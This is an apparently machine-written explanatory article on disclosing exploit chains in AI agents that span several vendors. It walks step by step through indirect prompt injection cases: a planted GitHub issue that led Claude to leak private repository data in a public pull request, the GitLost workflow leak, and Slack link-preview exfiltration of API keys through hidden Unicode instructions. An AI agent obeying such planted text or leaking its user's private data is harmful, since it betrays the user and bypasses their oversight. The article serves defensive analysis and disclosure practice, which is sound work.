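# Coordinating the Disclosure of AI Agent Exploit Chains That Span Several Vendors

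## Exploit chains in AI agents and how vulnerabilities are normally disclosed

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions such as reading files, posting messages or running commands. It chooses each action based partly on the text it has just read. Many of the tools come from companies other than the one that trained the model. An exploit chain is a sequence of steps that together cause harm, though each step may be harmless or intended behavior on its own. In an agent, the steps can involve products from four or five companies.

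Software security has a long-standing procedure, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, for handling a flaw in one vendor's product. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, and the two agree on when to publish it. This procedure is harder to follow when an exploit chain spans several vendors. The finder may not know whom to tell, each vendor may consider the fix someone else's job, and one party can expose the customers of all the others by publishing early.

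### The parts of an agent and who owns them

Suppose an office worker asks an assistant on a laptop to go through the morning's email and file the invoices. The model reads text and proposes actions, but it cannot open a mailbox by itself. The worker runs an application called the host, such as Claude Desktop or a code editor, which passes text to the model and carries out the actions the model proposes. The host reaches the mailbox through another program, which offers tools such as "search mail" and connects to the outside service that stores the mail. The worker or an IT department has chosen which accounts the assistant may reach and which actions need manual approval.

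Hosts and tool programs now commonly communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. A program that offers tools or data through MCP is called an MCP server. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released the protocol in November 2024. The protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation, in December 2025, according to *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* by core maintainer McCaffrey (2026). Developers download the main software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code for building on the protocol, close to half a billion times a month, according to MCP's release announcement (2026).

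| Part | What it does | Usual owner | What the owner can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads text and proposes the next action | An AI developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google | Training against hidden instructions |
| Host | Runs the agent and carries text between model and tools | An application maker, sometimes the AI developer itself | Approval prompts, limits on what passes between tools |
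| MCP server | Offers particular tools or data | The company behind the outside service, or an independent developer | Which tools exist and how much each can reach |
| Outside service | Stores the data or performs the action | A mail provider, chat platform or code-hosting site | What strangers can post, what leaves the service |
| User settings | Fix the connected servers, accounts and approvals | The user or employer | Disconnecting a tool, narrowing its access |

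A step's owner is the party that can change the software or service in which the step happens. One company can own several parts, as Anthropic does by making both a model and the hosts that run it. But the directory of MCP servers for Claude has more than 950 entries, and companies such as Figma and Zoom build their own servers, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

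The Model Context Protocol project describes an architecture in which the host opens a separate connection to each server, holds the full conversation and controls what passes between servers. Each server receives only the information it needs. This protects privacy, but it also means that the maker of a mail server can't know that an agent using it on a customer's laptop can also post to a public website.

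Who owns the settings is less clear than the table suggests. The Model Context Protocol specification (2025) requires hosts to get the user's explicit consent before they expose user data to a server. But users start from defaults that the host's maker chose, and those defaults change. According to Willison's 2026 notes on the lethal trifecta, Anthropic has made "auto mode", in which its coding agent proceeds without asking the user to approve each action, the default on several paid plans. The July 2026 version of MCP also leaves some security decisions that the protocol used to enforce to server developers and platform operators, according to an analysis by the security company Akamai reported in SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* (2026).

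### Indirect prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

A language model receives everything as text, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page it has just fetched. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) explains that an agent has no structural means of telling these apart. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker who cannot address the model directly exploits this by hiding an instruction in something the agent will read later. The agent may then follow the instruction as if the user had given it. Email makes this easy because anyone who knows the address can send the assistant a message.

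The programmer and writer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to produce embarrassing or forbidden output. Confusing the two makes it harder to report flaws, because developers who mistake prompt injection for jailbreaking often ignore it, believing that embarrassing output is the model maker's problem.

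Models do not follow every hidden instruction, and published success rates can overstate how often they do. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* scored the same recordings of agent runs in two ways. The success rate was 21.7% when an attack counted as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker was targeting, but 1.2% when the agent also had to pass that tool the attacker's chosen inputs. One model's rate fell from a reported 62.8% to zero because it had reached the hidden text in 41 of 43 attacks and declined to follow it each time. Still, *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) cites a large competition in which vulnerability to hidden instructions persisted across model families, although attacks often failed to carry over between open models and the leading commercial ones. A finder's demonstration that works on one model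 may therefore fail on another, and a vendor's failure to reproduce an attack does not prove that the chain is gone.

The harm a successful injection can do depends on what the agent can reach. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these largely prevents data theft, because the attacker then has little worth stealing, no way to inject instructions, or no way to get the data out. An agent that cannot send data out might still delete or alter things, a danger the trifecta does not cover. Blocking every way out is hard. Any tool that can request a web address can leak data, because the address itself can contain the stolen text. An image that the host loads or a link that the user clicks can leak data in the same way.

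By Willison's count, vendors promptly fixed almost all of the dozens of earlier cases in single products, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. They could do this because they controlled the whole product. MCP encourages users to combine tools from different sources, although a single server can be enough. Willison pointed out in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) that GitHub's official server supplied all three ingredients by itself. When users combine tools, Willison thinks vendors can do nothing. That seems too strong, because the host controls what passes between servers, and its maker could require approval before text from a private folder leaves through another tool. But the host maker has no reliable way to tell a theft from a transfer the user wanted.

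### Disclosure between one finder and one vendor

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has long coordinated vulnerability reports. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the ordinary process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. In a simple case, the process starts when a researcher notices that changing one number in a photo service's web address opens a stranger's private album.

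The researcher looks up the vendor's disclosure policy and sends a private report with the smallest demonstration that proves the flaw exists. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) describes how the vendor should respond. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote the guide with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts. The vendor should acknowledge the report within a stated time, such as two or three business days, through a channel separate from customer support, where such reports tend to get lost. Its staff should then confirm the flaw, judge its severity and prepare a repair, ideally letting the researcher test it.

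Both sides agree to keep the flaw secret until the fix is ready, which is called an embargo. The vendor then publishes an advisory that tells customers which versions have the flaw and what to do about it. CISA cautions against long embargoes because an attacker may find the same flaw independently, and notes that each additional party who knows about the flaw makes a leak more likely. The risk of a leak is small when only two parties know.

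The advisory normally comes with a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) record, a public entry that gives one vulnerability a unique number. Customers, other vendors and scanning tools can use the number to refer to the same flaw. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) are authorised to assign these numbers within a stated scope. Many CNAs are vendors that cover their own products, so the vendor responsible for a flaw often writes the public record of it.

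Records also commonly carry a severity score from 0 to 10, calculated using the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (CVSS) from FIRST, an international forum of security response teams. In the current version, an analyst rates the harm to the "vulnerable system" separately from the harm to any "subsequent system", according to a guide by the security company Sophos.

All of this depends on identifying a vulnerable product. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more exploitable weaknesses "in a Product", and every record must list at least one product that the flaw affects or may affect. Scoring a flaw with CVSS also requires someone to identify the vulnerable system first. In the photo service example, the vulnerable product is obvious.

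Security practitioners developed these disclosure practices over three decades, but *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for a reporting system for AI flaws, finds that they offer no precedent for many cases specific to machine learning. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) observe that earlier work had concentrated on cases with one researcher and one vendor, and aim to cover flaws that could affect a wide range of vendors at once. Their example is Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the web relied on.

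### Shared-component flaws and composed chains

Heartbleed was a shared-component flaw, meaning that many products had the same defect because they contained the same code. Coordinating the disclosure of such a flaw can be exhausting. The "upstream" maker of the component has to prepare a fix, and every "downstream" product built on it has to adopt that fix, preferably before anyone publishes the flaw. But everyone can agree on where the defect is. The Model Context Protocol project already plans for shared flaws. When someone reports a flaw in one of its official SDKs, the maintainers check whether the other SDKs have it too, so that all the fixes and advisories can come out together.

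In a composed chain, different products each supply a different step, and none of them need contain a coding error.

Both can happen to a hypothetical travel agency whose assistant uses three MCP servers from different companies: one for the calendar, one for a folder of client documents and one that fills in web forms. If all three servers use the same library to unpack attachments, and a malformed attachment can make that library run an attacker's code, then the library is vulnerable and so are the servers. The library's maker fixes the code, the server makers release new versions, and one CVE record covers all four products.

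Now suppose the library has no flaw. A stranger sends the agency a meeting invitation whose description contains an instruction for the assistant to copy passport numbers from the client folder into a form at a web address. The calendar service accepts invitations from strangers, as calendars do, and the calendar server returns the description in full. The model follows the instruction. The document server returns the file because the agency gave the assistant access to that folder, and the form tool submits the form.

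Several parties could break this chain, but each fix has a drawback. The calendar company could strip the text from strangers' invitations, but this would also remove agendas and dial-in numbers. The host maker could require approval for every form, but the staff would probably soon approve them without reading. The model's developer can train it to resist such instructions, which makes the attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out. The agency could disconnect the form tool, but that tool may be why it wanted an assistant.

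Every product here worked as its maker intended, so the code doesn't show which one is vulnerable, though a maker's promises sometimes do. If the host's maker had advertised that the assistant always asks before sending out client data, and it did not ask, the host would be at fault. Without such a promise, each recipient of the report can sincerely blame another product. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) describes five disclosures to four organisations about malicious MCP tools, all of which were rejected.

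OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* (2026) describes a vulnerability in the official MCP SDKs. The SDKs let an application start an MCP server on its own machine by running a command from its configuration, so an outsider who can influence that configuration can choose the command. OX Security, which sells protection against this problem, lists ten affected products with CVE numbers, three of which had been patched when it published. It reports that Anthropic declined to change the design, called the behaviour "expected" and said developers must sanitise the input themselves.

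The case so far involves a shared component and a dispute over whether to change the component or the products built on it. However, one of the ten is the code editor Windsurf, where the attack begins with prompt injection and needs no action from the user. The editor's agent follows the attacker's text, and the SDK runs the command in a later step. Changing the SDK could stop the command from running, but the agent would still follow instructions hidden in what it reads, and the attacker might be able to use another tool on the same machine for the last step.

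## The 2025 GitHub private-repository leak, step by step

On 26 May 2025 the Zurich security company Invariant Labs published an attack in which a stranger's post led an AI agent to reveal its owner's private data. Every product in the chain worked as designed. The account, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), prompted Willison's remark that GitHub's server supplied the whole lethal trifecta by itself.

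### From a planted issue to a public pull request

GitHub stores a software project's files and their history in a repository. Anyone can read a public repository and, by default, open an "issue" there, which is a post reporting a bug or asking for a change. Only people the owner has let in can see a private repository. Many developers keep both kinds under one account. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent work in that account with an access token, a credential the user creates that determines what the agent can reach. If the token covers the whole account, the agent can read everything the user can.

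The researchers set up a small GitHub account to attack, with a simple Pac-Man game in a public repository and personal projects in several private ones. They connected the account to Claude Desktop and chose Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model.

Playing the attacker, the researchers opened an issue on the game's repository. In it they praised the game and said it was a pity that so few people knew its author. To fix this, they proposed reading the README files of all the author's repositories (a README introduces a project to visitors), adding a chapter about the author to the game's own README, and listing every other repository the author was working on. The issue's text, which Willison reproduced, includes the assurance that the author "does not care about privacy". The researchers hid none of the text, and they named no private repository because they didn't need to know that one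 existed.

The owner now asks Claude to look at the open issues in the public repository. Claude uses the server's tool for listing issues, which returns them all, including the planted one. Claude treats the planted text as a task. It reads the private repositories, which the owner's token permits, and writes the new chapter. Then it proposes the change to the game's repository by opening a pull request, which the owner can accept or reject. Rejecting it doesn't undo the leak because, according to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, anyone can read a pull request in a public repository, even if the text never reaches the README.

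The pull request named private repositories, including one called Jupiter Star, and revealed the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

Claude Desktop asks the user by default to confirm each tool call, so the owner had several chances to stop the attack. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner reply that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching what the agent does, but they give no figure. An attentive owner might well have wondered why a question about a Pac-Man game required reading a private repository. Still, the same owner may approve dozens of calls in an afternoon, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* points out that confirmation protects people only if they check the details of every action. The demonstration therefore depends on a user who has switched approvals off or clicks through them. Both kinds of user are common enough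 for the attack to matter, though an attacker can't count on finding one.

Invariant calls this pattern a "toxic agent flow", in which an indirect prompt injection triggers a harmful sequence of tool calls. The researchers contrast it with tool poisoning, in which the attacker supplies a malicious tool. Here the user had installed only GitHub's official server, and inspecting that server for malicious code would have found none. The researchers report that many off-the-shelf prompt injection detectors also missed the attack, but they don't name the detectors or give detection rates.

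### Steps, owners and repairs

Because no part of the chain is broken, listing its actions is more useful than looking for a fault. For each action, the list gives the owner, the smallest change that would stop it, what users would lose by that change, and whether the chain would still work if that were the only change made. The last entry shows whether the change is a repair or only reduces the risk, and it is the entry owners are most likely to dispute.

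| Step | Owner | Repair open to the owner | Cost in function | Breaks the chain alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's issue appears in the public repository | GitHub, as platform | Let only collaborators open issues | The project loses bug reports from outsiders | Yes, if comments and pull requests get the same limit |
| The server returns the issue's text to the agent | GitHub, as MCP server maintainer | Return only text from people who may change the code | The agent can't sort or answer outsiders' reports | Yes, if every reading tool applies the filter |
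| The model follows the planted text | Anthropic, as model provider | Train the model to resist such text | The agent may ignore some genuine requests in issues | No, it only makes success less likely |
| The agent reads private repositories with the owner's token | The user | Create a token for the public repository only | Separate tokens for separate projects | Yes |
| The host lets the agent go from one repository to another | The host's maker, here also Anthropic | Allow one repository per session | No tasks that span repositories | Yes, if the rule also covers searches across repositories |
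| The host sends the public pull request without asking | The host's maker and the user | Always ask before a public post that follows a private read | More interruptions, even under "Always Allow" | Only if the user reads the request |
| The server opens the pull request | GitHub, as MCP server maintainer | Refuse public posts after private reads on the same connection | No copying of finished work from private to public projects | Yes, while the data leaves through this server |

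Three parties fill the five roles here, because GitHub runs both the platform and the server, and Anthropic makes both the model and the host. If a developer used the same server from another company's code editor, that company would be a fourth party. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner write that the attack affects any agent that uses the server, whatever the model or host. A fix in the server would therefore reach users of every host, while a fix in Claude Desktop would reach only its own users.

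The user's repair requires no work from anyone else. With a token that covers only the game's repository, Claude could still read the planted issue and try to follow its instructions, but the server could not return any private files. Invariant's first recommendation is also to limit an agent's access to the repositories it needs. But people give agents broad tokens because narrow ones are inconvenient. A developer who moves between one public project and four private ones would need several tokens and have to switch between them, and the researchers concede that such permissions often restrict agents too rigidly.

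A narrow token also doesn't prevent other kinds of harm. An agent with permission to change the game's code can still damage the game. *Pulling on the thread of MCP risks*, an article by the security vendor Formal, makes this argument about injected instructions to merge pull requests (accept proposed changes into the code). Correct repository permissions prevent the data leak, but GitHub's permissions can't prevent an unwanted merge without severely limiting what the agent can do.

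Invariant's alternative is a rule that limits each session to one repository. A program between the host and the server examines the tool calls in order. If two calls act on repositories with different names or different owners, the program blocks the later one. In the demonstration, listing the Pac-Man repository's issues would have tied the session to that repository, and the program would have blocked the attempt to read a private README before any private text entered the conversation. The owner could keep a broad token and start a new session to work on another repository.

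The rule restricts more than is needed to stop the attack, since it also prevents a developer from fixing a private library and the private application that uses it in one session. The rule as printed compares the repository named in each call, but according to the code documentation on pkg.go.dev, GitHub's server also has tools that search many repositories at once and return the matches together, so those calls have no single repository to compare. Whoever enforces the rule has to handle searches separately, or the agent might still collect the names of private projects, which were part of what leaked.

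### A critical vulnerability without faulty code

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner first announce "a critical vulnerability with the official GitHub MCP server". They later write that the problem is architectural rather than a flaw in the server's code, and that GitHub alone cannot resolve it by changing the server. In their conclusion, they again describe it as a critical vulnerability affecting the server.

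The two statements are consistent if the announcement means that users of the server are exposed and the later passage describes where the cause lies. But most administrators would take a critical vulnerability in a product to mean that they should install a newer version, and there was none to install. "Critical" also has a fixed meaning in CVSS, a score of 9.0 or above, but the researchers published no score. They also gave no CVE number or range of affected versions, either of which would have been hard to supply for a server whose code they had just cleared.

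The researchers' claim that GitHub could not fix the problem alone is right about toxic agent flows in general but too strong for the case they demonstrated. Both the private read and the public post went through GitHub's server. Each call identified its repository, and GitHub knows which repositories are private. The server could have refused the pull request on that basis, with the drawback given in the table. GitHub could not prevent the leak if the agent posted the private files through another company's chat tool, because only the host has access to the calls to both servers. The researchers therefore have good reason to want controls that cover the whole agent.

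Invariant's report describes a critical vulnerability but contains no request for GitHub or Anthropic to make any particular change. Its recommendations are for the people who deploy agents. For both access control and monitoring, it recommends Invariant's own products, Guardrails and MCP-scan, though that doesn't make the advice wrong.

The public record does not show whether anyone told GitHub or Anthropic about the attack before Invariant published its post. The post contains no disclosure timeline and mentions no reply from either company. DevClass and heise online covered the attack without quoting either one. Invariant may have written to both privately, but without a public record, anyone who later reported a similar chain could not cite an accepted or rejected report as a precedent. Publishing at once did let users restrict their tokens' permissions the same day, without waiting for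 a vendor.

### What GitHub changed

GitHub's position has to be inferred from what it released. In August 2025, GitHub announced that the remote version of its server, which it hosts itself, would scan the inputs of all tool calls involving public repositories for exposed secrets, meaning credentials such as tokens or keys. The server blocks any call that contains one, though the user can usually choose to go ahead. The protection is on by default for public repositories.

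GitHub presented the scan as a defence against prompt injection but warned that it would not stop leaks of data that isn't secret in this technical sense. The scan would not have blocked the pull request in Invariant's demonstration, because the salary and the plan to emigrate that it exposed are private but don't look like credentials.

GitHub made two further changes on 10 December 2025 (GitHub, 2025). One was to clean the text of issues and pull requests by default before passing it to the model, removing invisible characters, unsafe HTML and parts of code blocks that the web page doesn't display. This stops attackers who hide instructions from human readers, but it would not have stopped the Pac-Man issue, which was written in visible, plain English.

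The other change, lockdown mode, does address the issue's text. When a user switches it on, the server checks whether the author of a piece of text in a public repository has push access, the right to change the code directly. If the author lacks it, a request to read that issue or pull request returns an error, and the server filters outsiders' comments and reviews out of longer results. Private repositories work as before. During the first press coverage, DevClass described a proposal for an optional filter of this kind and called it interesting but crude, because it would remove many useful contributions.

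That objection still holds. Most issues on public projects come from people who are not members, so an agent in lockdown mode can't help a maintainer with most of the incoming reports. It is also unclear whether the mode covers the tool that lists a repository's issues, which the demonstration used first. The announcement names the tools that read a single issue, its comments and its sub-issues, but not the listing tool. Elsewhere, GitHub describes the mode more broadly, as filtering issues, pull requests, comments and discussions.

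Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) reports a small test from August 2026, covering only two issues. With lockdown mode off, the server returned the full text of an issue by an author with no connection to the repository. With it on, the same request failed, as did a request for a second issue, whose author probably did have push access. The error messages make the reason fairly clear. The tester was not a collaborator on the repository, so GitHub did not let the tester's token look up the author's rights. The mode suits maintainers protecting their own projects, but it is close to useless for an agent that reads other people's.

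Lockdown mode later proved to have its own flaw, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) dates to 25 June 2026. One copy of the server can handle many users over the web. To judge whether a text is safe, the server must check with GitHub whether the repository is private and whether the author has push access, and the results depend on whose credentials it uses. The faulty code created a single component for these checks, with the credentials of the first user to connect, and then used it for everybody.

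According to GitHub's advisory, which Docker's *CVE-2026-48529* reproduces, the server would judge the second user's content by the first user's view. If the first user couldn't see a private repository that the second user could, the server might pass an outsider's text to the model as safe. If the first user's token expired, the safety check failed for all users until someone restarted the server. GitHub scored the flaw 6.0, or medium. It affected versions from 0.22.0 until the fix in 1.1.2, according to NIST's *CVE-2026-48529 Detail* (2026). The security company Aikido lists an earlier mistake in the mode's authorisation checks, which GitHub corrected in version 1.0.3.

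The ordinary disclosure procedure handled CVE-2026-48529 easily because one company owned the code, the code did something its developers had not intended, and customers could install a repaired version. The attack that lockdown mode exists to prevent affects its victims much more, but a CVE record for it could not list a single owner of the code, an unintended behavior, or a repaired version.

### What still works

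Outsiders can still write issues in public repositories, and GitHub's server still passes the visible text of those issues to the agent unless the user turns on lockdown mode. Users can still create a token for a whole account and approve tool calls in advance. If the model follows the planted text, it can still put private information into a public pull request, as long as the scanner doesn't recognise any of that information as a credential.

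A second demonstration, published in July 2026, supports most of that list. Noma Security called it GitLost. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the target as GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature that runs an AI agent automatically when something happens in a repository. Noma's workflow started when someone assigned an issue. The agent could read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones, and post a comment in reply.

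The planted issue looked like a routine note from a sales executive. It asked about the colour of a login page, then about a README in the public repository, and then, after the word "Additionally", about the same file in a private repository. Noma reported that adding "Additionally" got the request past GitHub's safeguards. The agent answered everything in a public comment, with no owner present to approve or refuse its actions.

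According to MCP Directory's *GitLost*, the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and reached the repositories through GitHub's MCP server. The server's token was read-only, but this did not prevent the leak because a separate tool published the comment. That tool was configured to limit the agent to one comment, but not to check where the comment's text came from.

GitLost is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. The leaked file was a README of a couple of lines, the researchers assigned the issue themselves to start the workflow, and they had supplied a token that could access the private repository. Several developers objected that supplying that token was the real mistake, an argument that comes up whenever a vendor refuses responsibility. MCP Directory replies that any demonstration has to create the conditions it is about, and that some organisations surely use such tokens. That seems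 fair, though nobody has counted them. GitLost also doesn't show how often a current model in Claude Desktop would obey the original Pac-Man issue.

This time there is some record of contact with the vendor. MCP Directory reports that Noma told GitHub before publishing, and that the remedy they discussed was a change to the documentation. There was no CVE number and no code fix. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* found that GitHub had yet to document the problem. GitHub's recommended mitigations include limiting an agent's token to a single repository, according to Forkast, which is the same fix that was left to the user in 2025.

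GitHub's parent company, Microsoft, has been working on a fix that targets the combination of steps. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* uses Invariant's attack as its opening example. The server labels everything it returns to record whether the text is trustworthy and whether it is private. The host keeps a running label for the whole conversation and always retains the more cautious value. The conversation is marked untrusted after the agent reads the planted issue, and also private after it reads a private file. A fixed rule that the model cannot override then prevents the agent from posting to a public place.

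This restricts the agent much less than limiting it to one repository per session. The agent can work across several private repositories, and it can read outsiders' issues and answer them in public, as long as it does not combine the two kinds of work. A developer who wants to publish something from a private project can receive an approval request, and these requests should be rare enough that people still read them.

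However, the repair needs two owners to act. GitHub's server supplies the labels only if the user enables them in the configuration, and a separate service enforces them, according to the documentation on pkg.go.dev. Microsoft built that enforcement into GitHub's command-line agent, Copilot CLI, as an experimental option that covers selected tools from GitHub's server and none from other MCP servers. It also added support to its own framework for building agents. The labels are in an optional field to keep older hosts working, so a host whose maker has not adopted the scheme will ignore them and send the pull request.

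## Leaks through chat platforms that fetch link previews

When a message contains a web address, many chat platforms fetch the page to show a title or image under the message, which developers call a link preview or "unfurling". If an agent has written private data into the address, the fetch delivers that data to whoever runs the website. The attacker doesn't need to see the message, whereas in the GitHub attacks the agent had to publish the stolen text where the attacker could read it.

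### How a preview sends data out

Suppose an attacker uses a prompt injection in a document to make an agent post a link to the attacker's website with a password added to the end of the address. The address is valid because web addresses often carry extra text after a question mark, such as search terms. When the agent posts the message, the platform's preview service requests the address without anyone clicking the link. The attacker's web server then records the full address, including the password, in its ordinary log of visits.

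Link previews worried security researchers before AI agents existed. MacRumors' *Link Previews in Popular Messaging Apps May Lead to Security Vulnerabilities* (2020) distinguishes apps that fetch the page on the recipient's device from apps that fetch it through an outside server. The danger then was that a malicious link could reveal the recipient's rough location or make a phone download an enormous file. The website received the full address in either design, but a person had usually chosen that address, whereas a prompt-injected agent writes a new one containing data its user never meant to send.

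Slack fetches links from its own servers. According to Slack's *Unfurling links in messages*, these servers must fetch every address in a message to find out what kind of content it leads to, and previews are on by default for messages from both people and apps. Slack may therefore fetch a page without showing a preview, so a message with no preview may still have leaked data.

Posting only to a private channel doesn't prevent the leak, because the channel restricts which people can read a message but the platform's preview service still processes it. The attacker doesn't need a Slack account or access to the channel. The employer's firewall is unlikely to help either, because the request to the attacker's site comes from Slack's network.

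When link previews are on, letting an agent post messages amounts to letting it send any private data it holds to any website. Restricting the agent to one private channel doesn't prevent this, but an administrator might assume it does and let the agent post without approval, expecting a strange message to colleagues at worst. Slack's own advice encourages this view of posting. In *Data & security best practices for agentic Slack apps*, updated in April 2026, Kemple classes permission to write messages as low-risk and suggests that organisations always allow it, but require approval for permission to read channel histories. The article doesn't mention previews. Its ranking is reasonable for an app that posts build reports, but not for an agent that can leak private data through previews.

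In 2023, security researcher Johann Rehberger built a chatbot for Discord and argued on his blog, Embrace The Red, that developers should treat whatever a model writes as untrusted. His post *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* demonstrated the preview leak on Slack in August 2024, three months before Anthropic released MCP, and gave the two settings that prevent it. Willison (2024) passed the warning on and said this way of stealing data was new to him.

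### The Slack MCP server case

Anthropic published a set of reference servers when it introduced the protocol. One of them let an agent read and post Slack messages, and it left link previews on. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes two attacks that exploit these previews.

In one attack, a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse a source file. The file contains instructions in Unicode characters that people can't see but the model can read. Claude Code opens a settings file, finds an API key (a credential that lets one program use another service), and posts a Slack message with a link that contains the key. If the link points to an image, the attacker receives the key several times, because separate Slack programs expand the link and fetch the image.

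The other attack uses Claude Desktop. A user asks Claude to summarize a document and post the summary to the team. The document contains an instruction to take the latest message from one Slack channel, put it into a link and post the link in a private channel. Claude does so, and Rehberger's web server receives the text of the message.

As in the GitHub case, the user must either approve the post or have switched approvals off. But an attentive user has less to notice here. The GitHub attack involved a public pull request, whereas here the agent asks permission to post to a channel the user trusts, during a task that involves posting there.

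Anthropic made the model, the host and the server in both demonstrations, and Slack performed the last step. Rehberger notes that other hosts, including Windsurf and VS Code, expose their users in the same way if they connect to this server.

Rehberger reported the flaw to Anthropic on 27 May 2025. On 29 May Anthropic archived the server on GitHub, which made its code read-only. Rehberger could not tell whether his report had prompted this. Anthropic was retiring many of its reference servers at about that time and had no plan to fix security flaws in them. After further discussion, Anthropic told him it had no objection to publication, and he gathered that it would not issue a CVE record.

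The repair that Anthropic chose not to make takes four lines of code. A program that posts to Slack can set two options, `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media`, to false. The first covers pages of text and the second covers images, video and audio. Slack's documentation says to set both to stop Slack from fetching the address. Rehberger added them to the server's two functions for posting and replying, and the previews stopped.

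The package had more than 14,000 downloads a week. Rehberger infers potentially tens of thousands of vulnerable installations, but downloads are a poor guide to that number. Automated systems may download the same package many times a day, and someone who installed it in March and left it running doesn't appear in June's figures.

Nothing in the public record shows that anyone notified Slack. The advisory mentions a report to Anthropic only, and neither it nor the CVE record includes a statement from Slack. Slack's developer documentation now advises developers to consider disabling previews for messages from a language model, and refers them to a page on data theft. The advice is undated, so it could be older or newer than Rehberger's report. Previews are still on by default, and each app's developer is responsible for turning them off.

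Slack's owner, Salesforce, knew about prompt injection through Slack before Anthropic's server existed, because it had already dealt with a related but different flaw. TechRadar's *Slack AI could be tricked into leaking login details and more* describes a 2024 report to Salesforce from the security company PromptArmor. An attacker could plant a prompt in a public channel and get Slack's own AI assistant to reveal API keys from a private channel that the attacker couldn't open.

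### Why the severity scores differ

On 2 July 2025, VulnCheck, a security company that can assign CVE numbers for other companies' products, assigned the flaw the number CVE-2025-34072. The copy of VulnCheck's record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists one affected product, Anthropic's Slack MCP server. The description names the Slack programs that make the outgoing requests, but the record doesn't list Slack as an affected vendor.

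That is defensible, since Slack had documented how to turn previews off and Anthropic's server didn't do so. But the CVE record covers only that server. If a company wrote its own Slack agent and omitted the same two settings, that agent has the same vulnerability without a CVE number.

VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* gives the flaw a CVSS score of 9.3 (critical). Rehberger scored it 7.5 (high) but did not publish the ratings behind his score. Many organisations set shorter deadlines for repairing critical flaws than high ones, so the difference can affect how soon they act.

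Using CVSS 4.0, VulnCheck rated the attack as easy, possible over the network, and in need of no account, special conditions or user action. It rated the loss of confidentiality on the server itself as high, with no other harm there. For other systems, it gave high ratings to all three kinds of harm that CVSS measures, which are exposure of data, unauthorised changes and loss of service.

Some of these ratings are hard to justify. The attack copies data, and the record's description mentions no other harm. A thief could use a stolen key to alter or shut down another system, but that would be a further attack. "No user action" is accurate in that nobody clicks, but in both demonstrations a user asks the agent to read the attacker's file. VulnCheck lists "all default deployments" as affected, whereas Rehberger calls the severity high only if the agent has access to private data and reads untrusted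 content. CISA's more cautious assessment in the same record is that a proof of concept exists, the technical impact is "partial", and attackers can't readily automate the attack.

The two scores may be closer than they look, because different versions of CVSS use different formulas. A network attack that needs no user action and only exposes data in the vulnerable system scores 7.5 in version 3.1 and 8.7 in version 4.0. If Rehberger used version 3.1 and rated the attack this way, two-thirds of the gap comes from the formula and the rest from the harm VulnCheck counted in other systems.

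Rehberger also asked several chatbots for a score. ChatGPT and Grok chose the same basic ratings under version 3.1, for which the formula gives 8.6, but they reported 9.1 and 9.3. Gemini gave 8.7 under version 4.0, and Claude didn't answer.

No official body has settled the matter. The US National Vulnerability Database often adds its own score, but its *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* (2025) did not include one, and GCVE's later copy shows the entry as "Deferred". That copy also includes an October 2026 forecast from EPSS, a statistical model, which estimated a 0.43% chance that attackers would exploit the flaw in the next 30 days.

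The databases also classify the flaw differently. VulnCheck classes it as exposure of sensitive information and improper input validation, which suggests that the server should have checked the messages it passed to Slack. Snyk's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* (2025) classes it as a failure to make text safe before a language model reads it. That failure occurs earlier in the chain, in the host and the model, and the two settings would not fix it.

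### When nobody maintains one of the steps

Snyk lists every version of the package as vulnerable and reports that no fixed version exists. An administrator who gets this warning from a scanning tool can remove the server, switch to another one, or copy the code and add the four lines, which means having to maintain the copy.

Rehberger recommends using servers from the company behind the product because they are more likely to receive security patches. Slack now runs its own MCP server, which can send messages to any type of conversation, and workspace administrators can approve or refuse the apps that connect to it. In its developer overview, Slack doesn't say whether the server turns off previews for those messages, and it tells users to think carefully before connecting other servers at the same time. Slack says elsewhere that its prompt injection mitigations and phishing address filter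 cover use through MCP. The filter might block a known malicious site but could easily miss a newly registered one. Customers who switch get a maintained server, but would still need to test whether it has the same leak.

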